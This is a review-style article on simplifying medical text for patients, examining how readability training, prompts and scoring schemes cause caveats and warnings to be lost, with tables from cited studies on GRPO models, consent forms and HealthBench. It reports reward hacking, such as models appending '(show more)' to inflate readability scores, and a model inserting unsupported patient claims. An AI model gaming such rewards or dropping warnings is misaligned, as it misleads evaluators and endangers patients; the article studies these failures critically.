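| Medical term in a 4% answer | +1.0 | −2.6 |
| Other word in a 4% answer | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Medical term in an 8% answer | −1.0 | −7.3 |
| Other word in an 8% answer | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The main difference, shown in the first row, is that ordinary GRPO makes a medical term more likely when it appears in one of the better answers, while the token-level version makes it less likely even there. This is useful when the term is jargon with a plain equivalent, but it also discourages the model from naming a drug that the patient must avoid.

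### What happened to accuracy

Qiu and colleagues trained three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and BioMistral 7B, a model that other researchers had adapted to medical text. They report that token-level training lowered the grade level by an average of 41.4% and the professional score by 73.3%, both large improvements. Averaging the results for the individual question types gives the same reduction in grade level but a reduction of about 71.5% in the professional score.

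The next table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice check. The untrained models had no readability instruction. The prompted models were told to write simply but had no training. The rows for all questions are calculated from the other rows.

| Model and question type | Untrained | Prompted | Token-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, suggestion | 72.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama, fact | 71.6% | 74.6% | 68.0% |
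| Llama, definition | 91.0% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Llama, rationale | 76.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| **Llama, all questions** | 75.6% | 77.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen, suggestion | 85.5% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen, fact | 79.3% | 69.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen, definition | 92.5% | 85.1% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, rationale | 86.2% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| **Qwen, all questions** | 84.6% | 74.1% | 79.5% |
| BioMistral, suggestion | 67.9% | 80.5% | 69.8% |
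| BioMistral, fact | 66.9% | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| BioMistral, definition | 86.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| BioMistral, rationale | 76.1% | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| **BioMistral, all questions** | 72.0% | 75.4% | 69.4% |

Accuracy was lower than in the untrained model in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question type, so Qiu and colleagues are too generous in describing the training as maintaining accuracy. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Some of the individual differences are tiny (1.5 points on the definition questions is a single question), but chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many in the same direction.

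The two largest falls were on questions that ask for a suggestion, where Qwen dropped 10.1 points and Llama 7.5. This matters because a missing condition can do the most harm in an answer that tells someone what to do. But BioMistral improved slightly on the same questions, so the pattern may not hold across models.

The trained versions of Llama and BioMistral were less accurate than the prompted versions on every type of question, while the trained version of Qwen was more accurate on every type. Prompting lowered Qwen's overall accuracy by 10.5 points, about twice as much as training did, so training is not always more damaging than a prompt. The prompt asked for a fifth-grade reading level and answers of about 63 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Qwen's prompted answers averaged between grade 3.6 and 5.0, depending on the question type, while the trained version's answers stayed closer to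 grade 6. The drop in accuracy with prompting may have come from the length limit, the lower reading level or both.

Qiu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between ordinary and token-level GRPO minimal, at 0.3%. That figure fits Qwen, but Llama and BioMistral scored 3.0 and 3.9 points lower overall with token-level training than with ordinary GRPO. These gaps are 16 and 21 questions out of 533, so part of them could be chance. Removing more of the medical terms may also have removed some of the information.

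A model can write at a low grade level and still be accurate. Qiu and colleagues gave the same prompt to 25 models, and OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 83.7%, with average grades between 3.1 and 4.7. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote at about the same level, between 2.8 and 4.5, but was only about 69% accurate. Even o4-mini's score is little evidence that it kept the caveats, because each multiple-choice question tests only one point.

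REPQA also presents each question on its own, whereas a real patient may have mentioned kidney disease three messages earlier. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added simulated earlier conversation or distracting remarks to four existing tests, one of them about health. Performance fell considerably on three of the four. The models had no readability training, but the result suggests that accuracy on isolated questions does not reliably predict whether a model will account for the exceptions that apply to a particular patient.

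### A target of zero medical terms

Qiu and colleagues set a target of zero for the professional score, meaning no medical terms. None of the 25 prompted models reached it. Their lowest average for any question type was 1.1%, and token-level training brought the lowest to 0.75%. A score near zero is reasonable for many public health questions, since someone who asks how to sleep better doesn't need technical vocabulary, but that reasoning doesn't apply to advice about medicines.

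One invented example is a set of instructions for simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Patients should not take simvastatin with the antibiotic clarithromycin because the combination can cause serious muscle damage.

> Take simvastatin at night. Do not take it with clarithromycin. Call us if you get muscle pain.

> Take your heart pill at night. Do not take it with some other pills. Call us if you get muscle pain.

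If the two drug names are the only words in either version that are on the list of medical terms, the professional score falls from 11.8% in the first version to zero in the second. The Flesch-Kincaid grade also falls, from 4.0 to 0.1. But a patient reading the second version can't tell which drug to avoid or which of their own pills the leaflet is about.

Explaining the drug names in plain words lowers the percentage but can't bring it to the target of zero, and the explanations may well use other words on the list, such as "cholesterol" and "antibiotic". A model can reach the target only by leaving out the names, so the remaining 1% or 2% may be the most useful part of the answer to this kind of question.

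### Rewards for common words and expert style

In *Health Text Simplification*, Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024) trained models to simplify web pages about digestive cancers. One of their comparison systems adapted an earlier method that rewarded a low Flesch-Kincaid grade, similarity to the original and common words. They dropped the reward for common words because it would penalise rare but medically important words.

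The researchers' own system combined the Flesch-Kincaid reward with a learned one. Two nurse oncologists and a nurse practitioner simplified text from 31 web pages, producing 1,183 pairs of original and simplified sentences. The researchers then trained a small model to tell original text from simplified text, and rewarded output that it classed as simplified. The best models trained this way outperformed GPT-4 on automatic measures and in expert judgement.

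The nurses lowered the average grade only from 8.5 to 7.4, so they did not reach the sixth-grade target themselves. They also kept terms that raise a formula's grade score. One original sentence said screening "can find precancerous polyps", which are abnormal growths in the bowel. The nurses explained the growths before naming them and wrote that screening "can help find" them, which is slightly more cautious. The grade for this passage still fell from 10.7 to 5.2, mostly because they split the sentence in two.

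A reward based on such examples can teach a model to explain a term instead of deleting it, but is less likely to teach it which warnings to keep. The nurses' examples are pairs of sentences, so they show how to reword a warning but provide little information about the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, report that a model can learn to write more simply without becoming less faithful to its source. They had a small model, Gemma 2B, simplify scientific abstracts after training it on pairs of abstracts and summaries for non-specialists. At first they rewarded the model for better scores on the Automated Readability Index, which uses characters per word and words per sentence. The model learned to compress the abstracts too much, sometimes to a single sentence.

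They then replaced the formula with separate rewards for common words and short sentences, and gave sentence length a small weight. They estimated how common a word is from English Wikipedia, where "big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" scores 7.3. A further penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point, since it might otherwise have learned to repeat one common word.

| Version | Automated Readability Index | Words per sentence |
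|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Trained on the readability formula | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Trained on word and sentence rewards | 12.5 | 17.7 |

The last two versions have almost the same readability score, but the model trained on the formula reached it mostly by shortening sentences, while the other model also chose more common words. The formula-trained model's score comes from before its training broke down, so the table makes that method look more stable than it was.

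The word and sentence rewards also had loopholes. Some outputs ended with "(show more)" or "All rights reserved", short phrases that improve a readability score without adding information. When Wang and colleagues gave sentence length more weight, such endings appeared within a few hundred training steps. Models trained for too long could also produce simple but "overly hedging" text. Training for easy words can therefore add empty hedges as well as remove ones that matter. Wang and colleagues chose a version of the model from just before its output started to deteriorate, which requires someone to monitor more than the readability score.

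Their evidence on faithfulness is limited. They measured similarity automatically for all 200 test abstracts but read the simplified versions of only 10, in which they found no invented claims. For any one model, finding no errors in 10 outputs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. None of the three people who checked the outputs specialized in all of the subjects, which ranged from chemistry to economics.

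Wang and colleagues were unsure whether one simplification contained a factual error. The original sentence said that zinc at high concentrations "inhibits the outward movement" of part of a channel in the cell membrane. The simplified version said that it "prevents the channel's parts from moving", which omits the direction and replaces "inhibits" with the stronger "prevents". The researchers gave priority to the general meaning. That is probably fine for a reader curious about biology, but the same kind of change in a leaflet could turn "this drug reduces the risk of a stroke" into "this drug prevents strokes".

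### When a score rewards brevity

A writer can keep a warning without worsening a text's readability score if the warning is plain enough. But when the score includes a penalty for length, even a plain warning counts against the text. Developers might have good reasons to add such a penalty, since patients are more likely to finish a short text and language models tend to write too much.

A hypothetical score out of 100 gives 70% of the weight to Flesch Reading Ease and 30% to length. The length component starts at 100 and loses one point for every five words, so a 200-word leaflet gets 60 for length. Adding a 100-word warning about side effects reduces this to 40, which lowers the total score by 6 points.

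To recover those 6 points without cutting any words, the writer has to raise Flesch Reading Ease by about 8.6. If the sentences stay the same length, this means removing about 0.1 syllables per word, or 30 syllables across the 300-word leaflet. That might be possible if the leaflet is full of long words, but if it is already plain, the easiest way to recover the points is to delete the warning.

Adding 100 words about the drug's history would lower the length component as much as adding a warning of the same length. A person can see that the history should be cut first, but a model trained on this score has no such guidance. If the warning has longer words than the history, deleting the warning will improve the score more.

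## Keeping caveats in easy text, and scoring for both

Simplified medical texts often lose caveats, but this loss may be avoidable. In many of the studies, the instructions were to make the text easier, with no mention of the warnings.

### Forced and avoidable trade-offs

A text has reached its limit when it can't be made easier without losing content. A text short of that limit can be made easier with no loss, or both easier and more complete. The tablet instructions with the warning about muscle pain were short of the limit, since plainer wording lowered their reading grade without removing any content.

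A single text that is easy to read and keeps the caveats proves that a trade-off was avoidable. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the trade-off was unavoidable, because a better writer or a newer model might succeed.

Long medical names are the most obvious candidates for a true limit on how far text can be simplified. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* deals with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. Answers about it need terms such as "hypokalemia" and "adrenal hyperplasia", and the paper warns that setting a sixth-grade target doesn't prove every term has a sixth-grade equivalent. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* also treats sixth grade as an aspiration, and adds that a drop from college to high-school level may still help some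 patients.

However, long names rarely force a high grade on a whole text, because a writer can put plain sentences around them. "Do not take simvastatin with clarithromycin" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.3. Here is a longer version:

> Do not take simvastatin with clarithromycin. The two can harm your muscles. Ask us before you start a new pill.

This scores 4.1 and keeps both names. The eight-grade drop overstates the improvement, since the names are as hard to read as before, but the reader now has a reason and an action to take.

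The longer version has 20 words instead of six. A grade-level target alone would therefore rarely force a writer to delete a warning, but a target combined with a word limit could. This fits the results for spine articles and discharge summaries, where length limits probably caused much of the loss.

### Telling the model what to cover

The clearest evidence of an avoidable trade-off comes from Mishra, Sarraju and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Prompts to Simplify Cardiovascular Disease Information*. They put 25 questions about preventing heart disease to GPT-4, using four kinds of prompt:

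- the question alone
- the question with a request for plain language
- the same request with a sample of simplified text on an unrelated subject
- a request for plain language with a short list of key points to cover

GPT-4 answered each question three times per prompt. Two heart specialists scored the answers against a list of required points and settled disagreements by discussion. A question counted as complete only if all three answers got full marks.

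| Prompt | Median Flesch-Kincaid grade | All three answers complete | Some complete | None complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 13.4 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 5 | 0 |
| Plain language | 9.7 | 8 (32%) | 9 | 8 |
| Plain language with a sample | 3.8 | 8 (32%) | 5 | 12 |
| Plain language with key points | 8.0 | 25 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The answers written with a list of key points were easier and more complete than the answers from the first two prompts, so neither of those prompts had reached the limit of how easy and complete an answer could be. The comparison with the third prompt is less clear, because its answers were four grades easier but much less complete. Mishra and colleagues didn't test a prompt with both a sample and a list, which might have produced complete answers at an even lower grade.

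Asking for plain language did not consistently remove safety information. When asked about the side effects of statins, GPT-4 gave three complete answers to the question alone, mixed answers when asked for plain language, and three complete answers when the plain-language prompt also included a sample. Results were worse for a question about what a coronary calcium score, which measures calcium in the heart's arteries, means when it is zero. All three answers were complete with the question alone, but none were complete with either prompt that asked for plain language without a list.

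With the list of key points, the median clause shrank from 15.0 words to 9.6, but the number of dependent clauses per main clause rose from 0.3 to 0.6. Dependent clauses often begin with words such as "if", "unless" and "because". The researchers did not check how many of these clauses were conditions, but the result shows that a text can have a lower reading grade and more of the kind of clause that can state a condition.

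This test covered one model, which is now old, and no patients read the answers. The strict definition of completeness also treats an answer that misses one point the same as one that misses five.

The bigger limitation is that the list came from people who already knew what a good answer should contain. A hospital can write such a list for each leaflet, but a patient who asks what to do about muscle pain from a statin can't, because they don't yet know what the answer should include.

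### Human writers who made texts longer

*Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared two fairly small models with human experts at simplifying biomedical abstracts. The human versions came from a public collection of 750 abstracts. The experts made the texts slightly longer on average, while the models shortened them by about a sixth.

| Measure | Human experts | Mistral Small 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
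|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the original | 109% | 83% | 85% |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Gunning Fog grade | 13.0 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Dale-Chall score | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

The models' versions score as more readable on Flesch-Kincaid and three other formulas, while the human versions score as more readable on Dale-Chall and Gunning Fog. Dale-Chall matched readers' ratings of scientific summaries better than Flesch-Kincaid did in Cachola and colleagues' test, which is a reason to trust its result here. But Githinji and colleagues also report that the human versions had longer sentences and more difficult words. Both worsen a Dale-Chall score, so the humans' large lead on that formula is hard to explain.

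The prompt prohibited summarising and required the models to account for every sentence, but it also encouraged some cutting. It instructed them to be concise and to remove confidence intervals and p-values, and it allowed them to drop whole sentences meant for scientists if this preserved the meaning. The study therefore can't show how much the models would have shortened the texts without these instructions.

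Longer model-written versions tended to be closer in meaning to the original, as scored by an automatic similarity measure (a correlation of 0.6). The correlation was only 0.2 for human-written versions, possibly because humans often add words to explain something rather than to keep more of the source.

*A cognitive accessibility review of national palliative care resources* describes a Canadian project in which a language specialist adapted government leaflets for people with cognitive disabilities. The specialist broke long paragraphs into short lines, replaced "decision points" with the question "What happens next?", and repeated the main ideas so that readers didn't have to remember them. Repetition adds words, so a tight word limit would discourage an edit that may help the people who find reading hardest.

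### Consent forms

Consent forms are a good place to look for text that is both easier to read and more complete, because every form has to cover a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives. Experts can score each of these without knowing who wrote the form.

In *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures*, Decker, Trang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to explain six operations at a sixth-grade level and compared its text with what five surgeons had written in real patients' consent forms. Blinded reviewers, all surgeons, scored each part from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (complete).

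| Part of the form | Surgeons | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Benefits | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Alternatives | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Overall impression | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Combined score | 1.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-3.5 had a higher combined score than the surgeons, but only because it scored higher on benefits, alternatives and overall impression. It did no better on risks, where most of the caveats in a consent form belong.

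The evidence that GPT-3.5's text was easier is also weak. The average grade level across four formulas was 12.9 for GPT-3.5 and 15.7 for the surgeons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). In Decker and colleagues' figures, the chatbot's text was slightly harder than the surgeons' for bowel removal (15.8 against 15.0), although they write that it was less complex for all six operations. None of the 36 texts scored as low as sixth grade on any formula.

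The surgeons set a fairly low standard for comparison, because some had recorded only that they discussed the risks with the patient, without listing them. Such a note may reflect a thorough conversation, but the patient can't reread the risks at home.

Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024) report a better result in *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*. They prompted GPT-4 to rewrite general consent forms from 15 American hospitals while preserving content and meaning. The median reading grade fell from 13.9 to 8.9, and the median length fell from 651 words to 483. Three doctors judged the content comparable in all 15 forms, and a malpractice defence lawyer judged the two versions of each form equally sufficient in law.

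GPT-4 then wrote new forms for five specific operations. They averaged grade 6.7 and got full marks on a 20-point scoring list, and specialist surgeons requested no changes. This is good evidence that a form can cover the standard headings at close to a sixth-grade level. But the three doctors who scored the forms also co-wrote the paper, and the scoring list sets minimum requirements, such as describing the operation and giving alternatives, so a form could meet them and still omit a particular risk.

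A later Korean study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found a loss in the risk section when GPT-4o simplified liver surgery consent forms from seven hospitals. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all essential information and make the text understandable to a seventh-grader. The forms became much easier to read by two Korean readability measures and lost a quarter of their words.

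Liver surgeons' average rating of the risk descriptions fell from 2.29 to 1.92 out of 3, and ratings fell at six of the seven hospitals. The fall was significant in a model that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters (p = 0.01) but not in a simpler test (p = 0.06). Ratings for benefits and alternatives changed little.

Oh and colleagues looked closely at the form whose risk score fell most. GPT-4o had kept the main list of complications but often removed how severe they could be, what they could lead to and how doctors would manage them. The entry for liver failure, for example, lost such details, and a checklist that recorded only whether the form mentioned liver failure would have missed this. Some of the drop in ratings may reflect tone, because the surgeons found the new text less professional.

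The instruction to keep "all essential information" lets the model decide what is essential, whereas the prompts in Mishra and colleagues' study named the essential points. This could explain why only the first approach lost content, although the two studies used different models, languages and tasks.

Naming the required content also carries a risk. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, gave DeepSeek-V4-pro the records of 70 patients starting drugs for rheumatic diseases, along with a standard list of what a consent form should cover. Blinded rheumatologists rated the model's texts higher than the doctors' texts on risks (a median of 15 points against 11) and alternatives (5 against 1). But the model's texts were harder to read, and 27.1% of them included a claim about the patient that the records didn't support, compared with none of the doctors'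 texts.

A model that has to write something under every heading may fill a gap with a plausible guess. Xie and colleagues recommend leaving "information not provided" in the text until a doctor can check. They found omissions in 8.6% of the model's texts and 20.0% of the doctors', but the difference could be due to chance.

Model-written text isn't always the more complete version. *Large language models in patient education* describes a study of consent forms for eyelid surgery in which plastic surgeons rated ChatGPT's versions as less accurate, informative and accessible than the originals. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* reports that non-medical staff gave ratings similar to the surgeons'.

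These studies show that model-written consent text can be more complete than what doctors write, and that it can be easier to read, but no single comparison with doctors' text firmly establishes both. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) add that the direct evidence consists of simulations and analyses of documents, so it is still unknown whether patients understand the new forms any better.

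### Scoring ease and completeness together

When a hospital or a program chooses between drafts, the choice depends on how it combines ease with completeness. The simplest method is a weighted sum of a readability score and a completeness score. Another method requires a draft to include every point on a list and score at or below a set grade, so extra ease cannot make up for a missing point.

These methods can favour different drafts. The following instructions are for alendronate, a drug for weak bones that can injure the gullet:

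> Take one alendronate tablet a week. Take it when you get up, before you eat. Swallow it whole with a full glass of water. Stay upright for thirty minutes. Never take two tablets in one day.

The required list has seven points: the weekly dose, taking it before food, swallowing it whole, the water, staying upright, the limit of one a day, and a warning about chest pain and trouble swallowing. The draft above has the first six. A second draft adds the warning in long words:

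> Stop taking it and contact your doctor immediately if you develop chest pain or difficulty swallowing.

A third draft puts it more plainly:

> Stop the tablets and call us if your chest hurts or it is hard to swallow.

The weighted sum in this example weights the Flesch Reading Ease score and the percentage of required points included in the draft equally. The ceiling is a sixth-grade reading level.

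| Draft | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Flesch Reading Ease | Required points | Weighted sum | Ceiling with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6 of 7 | 86.2 | Fails |
| Warning in long words | 5.5 | 71.1 | 7 of 7 | 85.6 | Passes |
| Warning in plain words | 2.8 | 90.7 | 7 of 7 | 95.3 | Passes |

If only the first two drafts exist, the one without the warning has the higher weighted sum, because leaving the warning out loses 7.1 points for completeness but gains 7.8 for ease. With the ceiling, that draft fails and the other passes. When the third draft is included, it ranks first under both methods, so a weighted sum is most harmful when nobody has looked for a plainer wording.

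Changing the weights can fix this example but not the general problem. If completeness counted for 60% of the total, the second draft would win, but it could lose again if its warning were wordier. REPQA's reward, also a weighted sum, has a more basic fault because it has no term for omitted caveats.

Sometimes no draft will meet the reading-level ceiling and include every warning on the required list, perhaps because the text can't be made any simpler without losing one. The hospital should then keep the list and either raise the ceiling or allow more words. If a program instead returns the easiest draft after several attempts, the list no longer protects the warnings. The list also has to name the sign, the action and the urgency of each warning, or a vague draft could pass.

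Harm-weighted scoring penalizes some omissions more than others, as IatroBench does. Suppose the alendronate warning counts for four points and each of the other six caveats for one. The draft without the warning then has 60% of the available points, and its weighted sum falls from 86.2 to 73.4, well below the second draft's 85.6. This helps rank imperfect drafts and decide which omissions to fix first. But clinicians have to agree on the weights, and a writer can still offset the loss of several minor caveats with a better readability score. Combining the methods would avoid much of this, because the most dangerous omissions would fail a draft automatically and the rest would be weighted.

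An automatic check can help reviewers find what is missing. *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer* compared the original and simplified leaflets both as whole texts and sentence by sentence. The sentence comparison can flag a warning that has no close match in the new version, which a similarity score for the whole text would hide. But because it compares short strings of characters, it may also flag a warning that the writer kept and reworded well.

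None of these methods measures comprehension. To measure it, researchers have to give the drafts to lay readers and ask questions based on the required list, such as "Your chest hurts after your third tablet. What should you do?" The questions also reveal omissions because they come from the list.

Such tests are slower and need enough readers to be informative. Even if 30 readers all answer correctly, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. They are also rare. Only 5 of the 18 studies in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Health Literacy* involved participants. A practical compromise is to use the ceiling and list on every draft and save reader tests for the leaflets where a mistake could do the most harm.

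### What existing instruments measure

Several instruments go further than readability formulas, but none of them checks a text against a list of the caveats it needs.

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) is a set of yes-or-no items published by AHRQ. Some items rate understandability, for example whether the text explains medical terms and has informative headings. Others rate actionability, or how clearly the text tells readers what to do. A leaflet gets credit for identifying at least one action, so "take one tablet a week" can earn that credit even if the leaflet omits the instruction to stop and call a doctor.

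PEMAT's understandability score can rise while a text loses most of its words. In Will and colleagues' study, Claude's rewrites of the heart charity's pages raised the average score from 75.5% to 85.4% and cut the average length from 663 words to 244. The pages may well have become easier to follow, but the score doesn't show what was in the 419 missing words.

The CDC Clear Communication Index has 20 items, and a text passes with a score of 90 out of 100. It rewards caution better than PEMAT does. A text gets credit on one item for explaining what experts know and don't know, and on another for covering both the risks and the benefits of the recommended behaviour. But if all 20 items apply, a text can fail both and still pass. A text can also get credit for covering risks if it mentions some but omits the most important one.

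DISCERN, an older instrument for information about treatments, has 16 questions scored from 1 to 5. Sriram, Bajaj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, used it to score ChatGPT's guides to breast cancer surgery. Asking for sixth-grade text lowered the median Flesch-Kincaid grade from 10.0 to 5.8, but the median DISCERN score fell only from 56.2 to 53.5, which was not a significant difference.

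This is encouraging evidence that text can keep its general quality when its reading grade drops a lot. It is weaker evidence about caveats, because only one DISCERN question covers the risks of each treatment. If the score for that question fell from 5 to 2, the total would fall by only three points, about as much as it did here.

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, comes closest to a required list. Each of its 5,000 health conversations has its own scoring criteria, written by doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it. A criterion can name a specific caveat, such as telling the user to go to an emergency department, and negative points can penalise dangerous advice.

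A HealthBench score is still a weighted sum, so an answer that misses a five-point warning but earns the other 45 available points scores 90%. HealthBench also tests answers to questions and doesn't compare a simplified leaflet with its source. It has no reading-grade target, and a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. InfiMed-ORBIT uses similar lists of criteria to train models. It shares the advantage of naming specific caveats, but it has the same weakness if points for other content can offset a missing caveat.

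A hospital could adapt HealthBench's approach by writing criteria for each leaflet, treating the most dangerous omissions as automatic failures, and setting a maximum reading grade. It could still use PEMAT to check the layout and wording. Writing the criteria takes clinicians' time, but a leaflet on methotrexate needs roughly the same warnings wherever it is used, so hospitals could share them.

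### Layered text

Layered text puts a short version first and more detail after it, on a second page or behind a link. Koliou and colleagues mention this as one way for language models to present approved information. Layering can ease the conflict between brevity and completeness, because the short version doesn't have to include everything.

Layering risks putting the caveats in the second layer. Google's AI Overviews reportedly put the disclaimer behind a "Show more" button, and a leaflet could do the same with a warning. Many readers will stop at the first layer, probably most often those who find reading hard. The first layer should therefore include anything that would change what a patient does in the next few days. For alendronate, that includes the warning about chest pain, but the explanation of how the drug strengthens bone can wait.

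Each layer also needs its own score. If a hospital averages the grade over the whole document, a very easy second layer can hide a difficult first one. The required list should apply to the first layer alone, because otherwise a warning that appears only on page four would count as present.

The first layer should also tell readers what they can find in the second. A line such as "page 3 explains what to do if you need dental work" would be more useful than a general link to further information.

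### Who checks the result

Most studies of simplification end by recommending expert review. Dave (2026), in *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, points out that this is realistic only when an institution does the simplifying. A hospital can have a doctor read a leaflet before publishing it, but when a patient pastes the leaflet into a chatbot at home, nobody reviews the chatbot's version.

Patients have good reason to ask chatbots for plain language, because the ordinary answers are still hard to read. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, from April 2026, reports median Flesch-Kincaid grades from 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to 16.4 for Qwen3-Max. But in the heart disease study, a prompt of this kind reduced the share of complete answers from 80% to 32%.

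A better prompt may help. Koliou and colleagues offer a sample prompt that restricts the model to an approved leaflet and requires it to keep the important risks, benefits and alternatives. The model must also "preserve every supplied number and time horizon" and refer the patient to the surgical team if information is missing. They intended the prompt for clinician-supervised editing and stress that nobody has validated it. In Oh and colleagues' study, however, a general instruction to keep essential information didn't prevent the loss of detail about risks.

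Hospitals could reduce the need for patients to write prompts by publishing a reviewed easy version of each leaflet beside the standard one, with a short list of essential warnings at the top of both. A patient who still used a chatbot would then paste in the list along with the leaflet, which might bring the result closer to what Mishra and colleagues achieved. This is untested but would be easy to try.

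Expert review has limits even when it happens. In the study of simplified German health texts that Dave's letter responds to, three reviewers looked for statements that were false or taken out of context. They agreed 54.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.264, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers had backgrounds in medical informatics, and the study attributes some of the disagreement to their lack of deep medical expertise.

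Dave argues that the figure can't show whether the reviewers disagreed because the texts were ambiguous or because the reviewers had different knowledge and standards. Using reviewers with more medical knowledge may not be enough, since the resident physicians in Zaretsky and colleagues' study also disagreed often. A list of required points should help, because "does the text include the instruction to stay upright for thirty minutes?" leaves less room for disagreement than "is this text complete?"

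Dave wants future studies to test whether experts can reliably identify clinically meaningful omissions, and whether their review gives a measurable advantage over having people write the text from the start. A hospital can run a small version of the first test by deleting a known warning from some of the drafts it sends to reviewers, counting how many of the deletions they catch, and restoring the warnings before publishing anything.
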